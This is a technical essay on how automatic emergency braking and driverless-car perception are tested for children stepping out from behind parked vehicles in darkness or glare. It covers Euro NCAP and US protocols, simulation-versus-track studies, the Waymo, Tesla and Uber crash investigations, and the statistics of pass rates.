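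Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, describes a test close to the van example in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). Testers park two vehicles beside the car's path, the smaller one next to the point where the child dummy will come out and the larger one behind it. The jointed dummy crosses on a moving platform at 5 km/h. The car's approach speed ranges from 10 to 60 km/h across tests, in steps of 10 km/h. The testers time the dummy so that a car that did not react would hit it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way across the car's front, measured from the side the dummy comes from. The six speeds and three contact points make 18 cases, which Euro NCAP lists for both day and night.

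The testers use a new car, bed in its brakes and set the sensitivity of the automatic braking to the middle of its range. The manufacturer can ask them to drive up to 100 km in ordinary traffic first, so that the sensors can calibrate. During a run, instruments record the movements of the car and the dummy 100 times a second, with positions accurate to 3 cm. To find when the car began to brake, the testers look for the first moment its deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then trace the record back to the point where the deceleration passed 1 m/s².

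These instruments do not record the perception system's output. A tester can calculate the time of exposure from the positions, but the interval between exposure and braking includes the detection delay, the car's decision time and the brakes' response time. Comparing day and night tests at the same speed and contact point would cancel most of the brakes' response time. If braking started 0.4 seconds after exposure by day and 0.6 seconds after exposure at night (invented figures), darkness would probably have added about 0.2 seconds to the detection delay.

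Euro NCAP describes the child as running, but 5 km/h is only 1.4 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s in the van example. At the slower speed, the child would be in view for longer before reaching the same point in front of the car, and the reaction window in the van example would be 1.73 seconds instead of 1.22. A car travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road could then take about 1.0 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes, instead of about 0.5. A pass at 5 km/h is therefore weak evidence that the car would avoid a child who is actually running. The time available also depends on the contact point. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the child takes 0.65 seconds to get from the 25% point to the 75% point, so the 25% cases leave the car the least time.

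For daytime tests, Euro NCAP requires even light of more than 2,000 lux, which an overcast sky can provide. No strong shadows are allowed except those of the car and the dummy, and in direct sunlight the car may not drive towards or away from the sun. These rules make results from different days comparable, but they exclude the dawn case. Read literally, they also exclude the noon case, in which the child steps out of the van's shadow.

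In the night-time crossing tests, the car uses dipped headlamps, and lamp posts may stand beside the track. Euro NCAP describes only one pedestrian test as having no street lamps, and in that test an adult walks along the road ahead of the car, in plain view. The night tests therefore seem to include the child behind the parked cars only when the street lamps are lit.

### One run per case

Before testing begins, the manufacturer predicts how the car will do in every case. Euro NCAP then randomly picks five of the 18 daytime cases and five of the 18 night-time cases, excluding any where the manufacturer predicts the worst result. The car normally gets one attempt at each. If it does worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car must match the prediction in both. Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h, so a car that touches the dummy at 1 km/h still matches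 a prediction of no contact.

Random checks make it risky for a manufacturer to exaggerate, but they are poor at finding a fault that occurs only sometimes. Suppose a car has a one-in-five chance of hitting the child in each run, whatever the case, and the manufacturer has predicted no contact. The car has a 93% chance of passing a given check, either at the first attempt (80%) or by failing once and then passing twice (13%), and a 69% chance of passing all five checks. A tester would need 14 clean runs of the same case to rule out a failure rate of one in five with 95% confidence.

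### Obstruction and darkness together

Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests cover these combinations:

| Pedestrian's action | Pedestrian's pace | Car's speed | Obstruction | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the near side | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | None | Day and night |
| Adult crosses from the far side | 8 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | None | Day and night |
| Child crosses from the near side | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Two parked vehicles | Day and night |
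| Adult walks ahead of the car | 5 km/h | 10 to 80 km/h | None | Day, and night without street lamps |
| Adult crosses while the car turns | 5 km/h | 10 to 25 km/h | None | No separate night test |

The day and night versions of the child test use the same child, parked vehicles, speeds and contact points, so they form a small test family. Together they account for half of the five points a car can earn for pedestrians crossing its path, split equally between day and night. Euro NCAP draws the cases separately for each version, so on average the testers run only one or two of the 18 cases in both lights. For the rest, any comparison between day and night depends partly on the manufacturer's predictions.

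The United States has two comparable sets of tests. One is part of FMVSS 127, a federal standard that will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles will have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The other set comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that publishes ratings for car buyers. Both sets include a child who comes out from behind parked vehicles, but only in daylight. Their night tests use adults in open view.

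| Programme | Child behind parked vehicles, day | Child behind parked vehicles, night | Adult in open view, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FMVSS 127 | Yes | No | Yes |
| IIHS | Yes | No | Yes |

A car could therefore meet the US standard and do well in the IIHS tests without ever being tested with a hidden child after dark. The image experiments suggested that darkness and occlusion together may cause a miss even when neither does alone, so a car that does well in separate tests of each could still miss such a child.

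The US standard is not yet binding on manufacturers. NHTSA issued it in May 2024. An amendment that November, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the test with the obstructed pedestrian, among other changes. An association of manufacturers challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court suspended the case the following month while the government reviewed the standard. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

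On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA completes the change, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, although some reports treat the extension as settled.

### Results in low light

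NHTSA justifies its proposed delay of the automatic emergency braking deadline partly with its own test results. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The systems did not consistently avoid contact, according to Jacob. In a notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency says it is uncertain whether manufacturers can meet the current deadline. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

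The tests are evidence that low light is still a practical problem for cars on sale. They are weaker evidence about the van example, because a general finding about low light doesn't give a collision rate for pedestrians, let alone hidden ones.

Clothing can also affect the results at night, and reflective clothing does not always help. In January 2025, IIHS published a small experiment with the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road, and the researchers changed the dummy's clothes between runs. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run. The Honda and the Mazda hit it in most runs, and they often failed to slow down when it wore reflective strips.

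Reflective strips send a headlamp's light back towards the car, so a human driver sees bright bands from far away. In a camera image, the same bands might saturate and break up the outline of the body. The detector's training data may also have included few people in reflective clothing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and three car models are too few to show how common the problem is. The Subaru's result does suggest that manufacturers can avoid it. A tester building a family of scenarios should treat reflective clothing as a separate value, not as the easiest case on a scale from dark to pale clothing.

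### Cases that a track leaves out

A track test can cover only a few cases. Euro NCAP tests on a dry surface, above 5°C, with no rain and visibility of more than 1 km. Of the 12 cases in the covering array for the van example, only the first (a child behind a parked car at noon on a dry road) resembles one of Euro NCAP's standard pedestrian tests. The others have a wet road, a hedge, a wheelchair user, a low sun or an adult behind an obstacle.

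The site is also simpler than a street. The background must be plain, with no highly reflective surfaces and no shapes that resemble the dummy, and the car may not pass under signs or bridges. These rules prevent accidental differences between laboratories, but they remove things that might confuse a detector. One adult dummy and one child dummy, both built to an international standard, represent all pedestrians.

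Manufacturers know the test conditions in advance, including the dummies, their pace and every speed, so they can adjust a car's software to these cases. Random selection doesn't prevent this, because it only decides which of the known cases the testers run. A good result may then exaggerate how well the car handles a child of a different size or pace.

Euro NCAP tries to limit this by adding complications, which it calls robustness layers, to its standard tests. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has sections on roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. The layers contribute only a tenth of the points for the child test. For layers that affect perception, the manufacturer must provide evidence from real driving, for example that the system can still detect and classify objects. This evidence is gathered in real light, but it doesn't compare the same event with and without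 glare, so it cannot show how much the glare mattered.

Simulation can supply the missing cases, and Euro NCAP already lets manufacturers base most of their predictions on it. Whether this is justified depends on how often track tests would give the same results as simulation.

### One driving system in three kinds of simulation

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by replacing one simulated part at a time with a real one. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, did this with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes many ordinary cars. They switched off its radar functions, so it depended entirely on the images it received, and compared three ways of testing it:

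| Test | Images | Movement of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | CARLA | A path recorded earlier |
| Simulated car | CARLA | CARLA's own model of a car |
| Real car on rollers | CARLA | Wheel speeds and steering measured on a 2019 Toyota RAV4 |

The fixed-path test is open-loop, and the other two are closed-loop. The hazard was a stopped vehicle on the road, 125 m ahead of the car's starting point. The car accelerated to 30 mph (48 km/h), a speed at which 125 m takes more than nine seconds to cover. The stopped vehicle was either a black saloon or an ambulance with reflective markings. Each appeared in a clear sunset, in heavy rain with some fog, with a low sun directly above it, and at night with headlamps on. The ambulance also appeared at midday. The team ran each combination five times with the real car, for a total of 45 runs.

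Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or a near miss, while runs with the simulated car showed almost no danger. Both cars used images from the same simulator and the same driving software, so most of the difference must lie in how the cars moved. CARLA's car responded much more strongly to openpilot's commands than the real car did. Part of the gap may come from a rough vehicle model, because the team gave the simulated car the weight and steering ratio of the RAV4 but the wheelbase of a Tesla. Still, a tester with only the simulated car would have missed the danger, even with better rendering.

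The real car braked least firmly for the black saloon at night, and some of those runs ended in collisions. Surprisingly, it stopped most safely with the low sun in front of it. To investigate, Beck and colleagues divided openpilot's estimate of the distance to the stopped vehicle by the true distance. A ratio above 1 means that openpilot overestimated the distance, which delays braking. Across the 45 runs, the safety margin tended to be smaller when the ratio was higher (a correlation of −0.89).

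The fixed-path test, which doesn't involve the brakes, predicted the same pattern. Its ratios, averaged over each of the nine combinations, had a correlation of −0.90 with the real car's safety margins. An open-loop test can therefore be a good guide to driving performance if it measures the error that the planner is sensitive to. However, this evidence consists of only nine averages, all from one system and one manoeuvre.

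Beck and colleagues then used the fixed-path test to try 333 sun positions and 95 fog levels. Fog had little effect up to about 40% of CARLA's maximum, after which openpilot increasingly overestimated the distance. The team estimated from the earlier pattern that the real car would crash above about 60%. Openpilot also badly overestimated the distance when the sun was behind the car and to the right, which the team attributes to the shadows of roadside pillars. The team did not repeat these runs with the real car.

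More importantly for the van example, the experiment used no camera. The real car physically braked and steered, but openpilot received its images directly from CARLA, so the simulated sun could not shine into a lens or saturate a sensor. The safe stops in low sun may reflect how CARLA draws the sun more than how the car would drive at dawn, and the team has no explanation for them.

### What 235 studies of the reality gap measured

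In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers have measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. They searched Scopus in May 2026 for peer-reviewed work in English published since 2018, and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. They split each experiment, and whatever it was compared against, into six parts, including the scenario, the perception and the vehicle's movement, and recorded whether each part was simulated or real. This breakdown matters because an experiment can be partly real and partly simulated, as the test with the RAV4 on rollers was.

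Three reviewers tested the classification on ten studies and agreed well. They later divided most of the screening among themselves, so one person alone decided whether to include some of the studies. The search also left out unpublished industrial work, which may well include many comparisons between track tests and simulations.

Of the 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 132 compared a simulation directly with a matching real case. Perception was the most common concern. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Even one of these 61 could report how much its rendered images differ from photographs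 and how often the car crashes without testing whether the image differences affect the crash rate.

Only eight studies reported how often a system passed or failed, or how often a driver had to take over. The literature therefore contains much more evidence about whether simulations resemble reality than about whether simulated and physical tests give the same pass-or-fail result.

When the verdicts differ, the direction of the difference matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues speak of false confidence when a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and of a false alarm when it fails only in simulation. They recommend reporting both, which requires a table of paired results. Here is an invented one for 100 cases:

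| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 6 (false confidence) |
| Fails in simulation | 4 (false alarms) | 10 |

Although the simulation and track verdicts agree in 90 of the 100 cases, the simulation missed six of the car's 16 failures on the track, more than a third. A manufacturer that relied on the simulation would not have known about those six failures, and would have done some unnecessary investigation because of the four false alarms. A stricter pass criterion in the simulator would usually reduce missed failures but increase false alarms.

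Tests need repeated runs both in simulation and on the track, because a car that behaves randomly can pass in one and fail in the other even when the simulator is perfect.

### Why a realistic image does not guarantee the same verdict

A flaw in a rendered image changes the verdict only if it changes the car's behavior enough to turn a pass into a failure. Suppose that the total delay in the van example is 0.50 seconds in simulation but 0.55 seconds on the track, perhaps because real sensor noise slows detection slightly. The car then needs a reaction window of 1.19 seconds in simulation and 1.24 seconds on the track. The available window is 1.22 seconds, so the car would stop in time in simulation but reach the child's path at about 7.5 km/h on the track. Euro NCAP's slower child gives a window of 1.73 seconds, so the car would stop in time in both tests.

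A simulator can therefore be good enough for easy cases but misleading for hard ones, so agreement with the track in a hundred easy cases proves little about the hard ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend pairing simulated and physical tests and reporting routine cases separately from those close to the limit. In a test family, the cases close to the limit would include those in which the light or the van's position leaves almost no margin.

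Image similarity scores cannot establish that a detector will respond to simulated images as it does to real ones. They measure how close a picture is to a photograph, but a detector may respond to features that barely affect the score. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic images can look alike and still produce different responses inside a neural network. The brightened night photographs in DarkDriving gave similar reason for caution. Eight of the 235 studies relied only on comparisons of image quality or image features.

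Even if two simulators agree that a car passes a test, the car may fail it on the road, because both simulators may share the same mistake, such as headlamps that are too bright.

Euro NCAP checks manufacturers' simulations against physical tests, but Lambertenghi and colleagues note that its procedure permits idealised perception. As with OnCue, official approval under those conditions cannot show how darkness affects the camera.

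### Checking simulated light against a real camera

The mapping groups perception studies by sensor rather than by lighting, so it does not show how many of the 56 camera perception studies checked a rendered night or a low sun. Three of the 235 studies used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray, which provide a physical reference for simulated weather but not for the sun.

Six studies used neural rendering, which builds a virtual scene from recorded images. These scenes can look very realistic, but like edited photographs, they keep the shadows of the original recording. In closed-loop tests, if the car brakes earlier than the recording vehicle did, the program also has to generate views from places where no camera ever was. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that a good match with the recording does not prove that these new views are accurate.

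To check the agreement directly, a crew could park a van on a closed site, put a child dummy beside it, measure the light from the lamps and headlamps, and film the dummy with the test car's own camera as it comes into view. The tester would then reproduce the scene in the simulator, run the same detector on both films, and compare the detection delays as well as the pixels. The DarkDriving site would suit this well because its lights are adjustable.

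In scenes with glare, the tester should also check that the simulated camera sets a similar exposure to the real one and that the same parts of the image saturate in both. If the simulator shows both the dawn sky and the child well exposed in one image, it has removed the main difficulty of the dawn case, and the car may pass for that reason alone.

At night, small errors in the simulated noise can matter just as much. In the idealised detector used earlier, the half-hidden child at night had a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.7, just below the threshold of 5. If a simulator made the noise 10% too weak, the ratio would rise to 5.2 and the detector would find the child. A person comparing the two images would probably not notice the difference.

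## Crashes and investigations on public roads

On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl ran out from beside a large SUV into the path of a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo, a real case similar to the van example. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Two federal agencies, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and NHTSA, opened investigations. The NTSB looks for the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, while NHTSA looks for safety defects and can require a recall.

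### A child behind an SUV in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from a school camera and from the car. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear daylight on a dry road, five vehicles were queued at a stop sign by an elementary school. A girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. A Waymo car with nobody on board was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It struck her near its front-right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its front.

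NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, not as part of a queue. The difference could affect how much caution the scene called for, but in both accounts a large vehicle stood between the girl and the approaching car.

In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo says its system detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge". The company also says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed and the braking, but gives no impact speed, exposure time or detection time. The detection delay is therefore not public, and Waymo is the only source for the claim of immediate detection.

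In the statement, Waymo also claims that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* reports this claim too. If the car and the human both brake at 8 m/s², the car takes 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human takes 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The modelled human therefore starts braking 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

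The model is probably NIEON, which Waymo's researchers developed for this kind of comparison. The name stands for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The driver's reaction time varies between events. The researchers estimate when the scene stops matching what the driver expected, then add a response time fitted to how people reacted in recorded crashes and near-crashes. They then put the modelled driver into a reconstruction of the event and calculate whether the car would have hit the other road user, and how fast.

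The model was peer reviewed, but its use in this crash was not. The result depends on when the girl became visible, how fast she ran and how hard the modelled driver would have braked, and Waymo's statement gives none of these. The statement also compares the two drivers "in this same situation", presumably with both approaching at 17 mph. A careful parent who had noticed the children and the crossing guard might have been driving at 12 mph. A driver doing the legal 25 mph, with the modelled driver's reaction time, would have reached the girl's path before starting to brake. The 14 mph figure accounts for reactions after the girl appeared, but not for the choice of speed before that.

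### Whether 17 mph was slow enough

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also plans to examine whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools and what this car did after the impact.

The car was traveling below the speed limit for the spot where it hit the girl. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

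A difference of 2 mph could have been enough to prevent the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it travels. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. To stop from 15 mph, the square has to fall by only 15² = 225. If the girl had come into view at the same distance and the car had braked from 15 mph with the same delay and braking strength, it would have stopped before reaching her, whatever that delay and strength were. The slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect, which adds to its margin.

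A car can therefore detect the child promptly and still have failed to anticipate her. The detector can report her in the first frame that shows her when the car is already going too fast to stop in the distance left. The stopping condition has separate terms for delay and speed. If the delay was already short in Santa Monica, a better detector might not have helped, but a planner that allowed for children appearing near a line of stopped cars outside a school would have had more room to stop.

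The calculation does not prove that the car should have been doing 15 mph, because it relies on Waymo's own impact speed and on hindsight about where the girl would appear. A car that slowed beside every queue would also make less progress, as the cautious planner in the OnCue simulations did. The case for slowing down is stronger here because the school, the time of day and the crossing guard all suggested that children were nearby before the girl came into view.

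NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations. It requested video synchronised with the car's planned path, its speed and the movements it predicted for other road users, and asked how the system detects children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers to these questions are blank. When NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined the probable cause. NHTSA opened its evaluation on 28 January and does not appear to have closed it.

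### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The light was good in Santa Monica. A larger NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns crashes in which the light may have been poor, or in which fog or dust obscured the view. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes but requires constant supervision by a human driver. Tesla says in a footnote on its website that the system does not make the car autonomous.

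NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. NHTSA has not found these vehicles to be defective. In the fatal crash, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

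FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that this software fails to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

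In the van example, a supervised system also has to recognise glare and warn the driver before there is any child to detect. The planner cannot tell a road with no child from one where glare has hidden the child, because both produce the same empty list. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, a warning at the moment of exposure is too late, since the reaction window is only 1.22 seconds. A tester could therefore run the dawn case without a child and record whether the system warns the driver.

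Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA notes Tesla's claim, made in an April 2025 earnings call, that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked for the tests behind that claim and for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. The agency also asked about a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Public answers would provide rare measurements of how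 well a car on sale perceives objects in glare.

The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and according to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness. EA26002 is therefore relevant to the test family's dawn case but has little bearing on an ordinary unlit night.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about individual crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still open. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the investigation may end without a finding of a defect or lead to a recall.

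### A pedestrian detected in the dark in Tempe

An older crash shows why it is risky to blame darkness for every collision at night. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was about 10 p.m., and she was not at a pedestrian crossing. NTSB reconstructed what the system registered in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

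| Time before impact | What the system registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects her, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the system assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
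| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises the danger and holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 s | It sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the radar detected her roughly 110 m away. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², it could have stopped in time even after a total delay of more than four seconds. The sensors detected her early enough, but the software took too long to respond.

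Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and could not use them to predict her path. It therefore treated an object newly classified as "unknown" as stationary, even if the object had been crossing the road for seconds. The design also did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber included the one-second pause deliberately, to avoid braking for false detections.

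None of these faults depends on the light, so a system with this design could have made the same mistakes at noon, though darkness may have made classification harder. Uber had switched off the car's standard emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and calculated that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them. Volvo was simulating its own product, but the results suggest that an ordinary production system could have coped with that road at night.

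The operator who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at her phone. The NTSB identified her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

### Pedestrian braking by day and at night

A crash database would record the Tempe crash as a collision in the dark, so a count of night-time collisions does not show how often sensors fail because of darkness. A better method is to compare, in the same light, cars with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Two studies have done this with human-driven cars, in which the system intervenes only in an emergency.

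*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Jessica Cicchino, IIHS, 2022) examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of US cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. It compared otherwise similar cars with and without the system, adjusting for differences such as drivers' age and sex. *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians and bicyclists* (Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, 2023) used Swedish crash records from 2015 to 2020.

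The Swedish team did not know how far each car had driven, so it used a method called induced exposure. It compared the number of pedestrian crashes with the number of times cars were struck from behind, a kind of crash that the system should not influence. Suppose that cars with the system hit 80 pedestrians, cars without it hit 100, and each group was struck from behind 1,000 times (invented figures). The system then appears to prevent 20% of pedestrian crashes. However, if sudden automatic braking causes some of the collisions from behind, the method exaggerates the benefit.

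| Light | Cicchino, reduction in pedestrian crashes | Kullgren and colleagues, reduction with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 27% | 8% (−7% to 23%) |
| Daylight | 32% | 18% (−1% to 37%), including twilight |
| Dark or twilight, with street lighting | 33% | Not separated |
| Dark, without street lighting | No difference found | Not separated |
| Dark, all roads | Not separated | No reduction found |

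Both studies found a smaller benefit, or none, in at least some kinds of darkness, which agrees with the low-light results on test tracks. The Swedish figures are weak evidence on their own because both intervals for pedestrians include zero. They are compatible with either a substantial benefit in daylight or a slight increase in crashes. Finding no reduction in crashes in the dark also does not show that the systems never work there, especially if the data contain few such crashes.

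Cicchino's distinction between lit and unlit roads is the most useful result. The system seemed to work as well under street lamps as in daylight, so the hour alone does not explain the failures. But Cicchino also found no benefit where the speed limit was at least 50 mph (80 km/h), and fast roads are often unlit. Speed may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of darkness. A test family can rule this out by keeping the speed the same with the lamps on and off.

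Neither study distinguishes between pedestrians who came out from behind an obstacle and those in open view. The cars studied are now at least six years old, and the results are averages over many models, which hide the differences between good and bad systems. The results are better evidence that light matters in ordinary traffic than of how a particular new car would respond to the child.

### What crash records leave out

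A crash database, like a search algorithm that looks for collisions, selects failures, so it does not show how often the same event ended safely. Suppose a fleet hits three children who step out from cover at noon and three who do so at dawn. The crash records look the same, but if the fleet met 3,000 such children at noon and 30 at dawn, the collision rates are 0.1% and 10%. Crash records also omit cars that never detected the child but avoided a collision because they happened to pass just before or after.

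Investigators can ask for part of the missing information. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had driven through a school zone. That count is closer to what is needed than total mileage, although most of those trips would have involved no child stepping out. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not for mileage in glare or fog, so even complete mileage data would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

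Crash records can also be incomplete or late. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The fatal crash in EA26002 happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024. A company that records its crashes more thoroughly can look more dangerous than one that misses some of them.

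Even basic facts about a crash may be uncertain. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active at impact. The crash cannot be used as evidence for or against the car's perception until someone examines the car's data.

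Other details exist but are not public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the Tesla investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report further deaths with one of Tesla's two assistance systems recorded as engaged, and question how much the public can learn from such records. Outsiders cannot calculate a detection delay without the technical information, though companies may have legitimate reasons to protect it.

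Standard crash records also lack detail on the conditions that a test family varies. They typically distinguish daylight from darkness with or without street lamps, but do not record the fraction of an object that was visible or the angle of the sun. A tester can work out the sun's position if the record gives the time, place and direction of travel. In Santa Monica at 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, for example, the sun was about 16° above the horizon in the southeast, so it was behind the northbound car and did not shine into its forward camera.

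An engineer could use the positions of the vehicles and the girl's path from the video to recreate the collision as a concrete scenario, then vary it. One version would put a low sun ahead of the car, and another would replace the Suburban with a lower vehicle. Only Waymo can run these cases with the software that was driving the car. Repeated runs at 15 and 17 mph would test whether the lower speed would have prevented the collision.

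## What passing every context can establish

Suppose that Waymo recreated the Santa Monica crash as a test family, with different sun positions, street lamps and parked vehicles, and that its car avoided the girl in every case. An engineer could then make four claims, each stronger than the last:

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The tester ran every listed combination | The simulator or the track crew really produced the listed conditions |
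| The car passed those runs | The labels and the pass criterion were right |
| The car would also pass at values between the tested ones | No failure lies between neighbouring values |
| The car is safe enough on the road | The cases represent the encounters the car will have, the results hold outside the simulator, and someone has decided how much risk is acceptable |

The first claim is false if the generator has silently replaced dawn with noon. The second claim covers only the runs that took place. If the tester runs each case once, a car that fails one of the 216 van cases half the time and always passes the others has an even chance of passing the whole set.

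### A failure between two sun angles

The third claim is justified only if there is reason to believe that the car's performance changes smoothly between tested values. It may not do so for sun angles. Suppose the sun is 15° to the van's side of the car's heading, the van is 5 m long, and the camera is 1.45 m above the road with a view that extends 20° above the horizontal. When the sun is 4° high, the van blocks it from the camera as the child comes into view and for about half a second afterwards. When the sun is 25° high, it is above the image. The detector could easily pass both cases. At 10°, however, the sun shines into the camera just over the van's roof, and the glare may hide the child.

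Smaller steps make such a miss less likely. If the detector fails only within a band 3° wide and the tester uses 10° steps, there is a 70% chance that the whole band lies between two tested values. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a more efficient method, which places tests at the edges of each range and wherever a small change could matter for safety. In this example, the sun clears the van's roof at about 7° and leaves the image at 20°, so a tester would choose angles just above and below both. The tester can calculate these two angles in advance from the geometry, but can't do the same for a threshold that exists only inside the neural network.

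### What 300 passes say about the failure rate

The fourth claim requires a failure rate. If a car fails in a share p of encounters, its chance of passing n independent encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 encounters, that chance is 4.9%, so a car that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight passes. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

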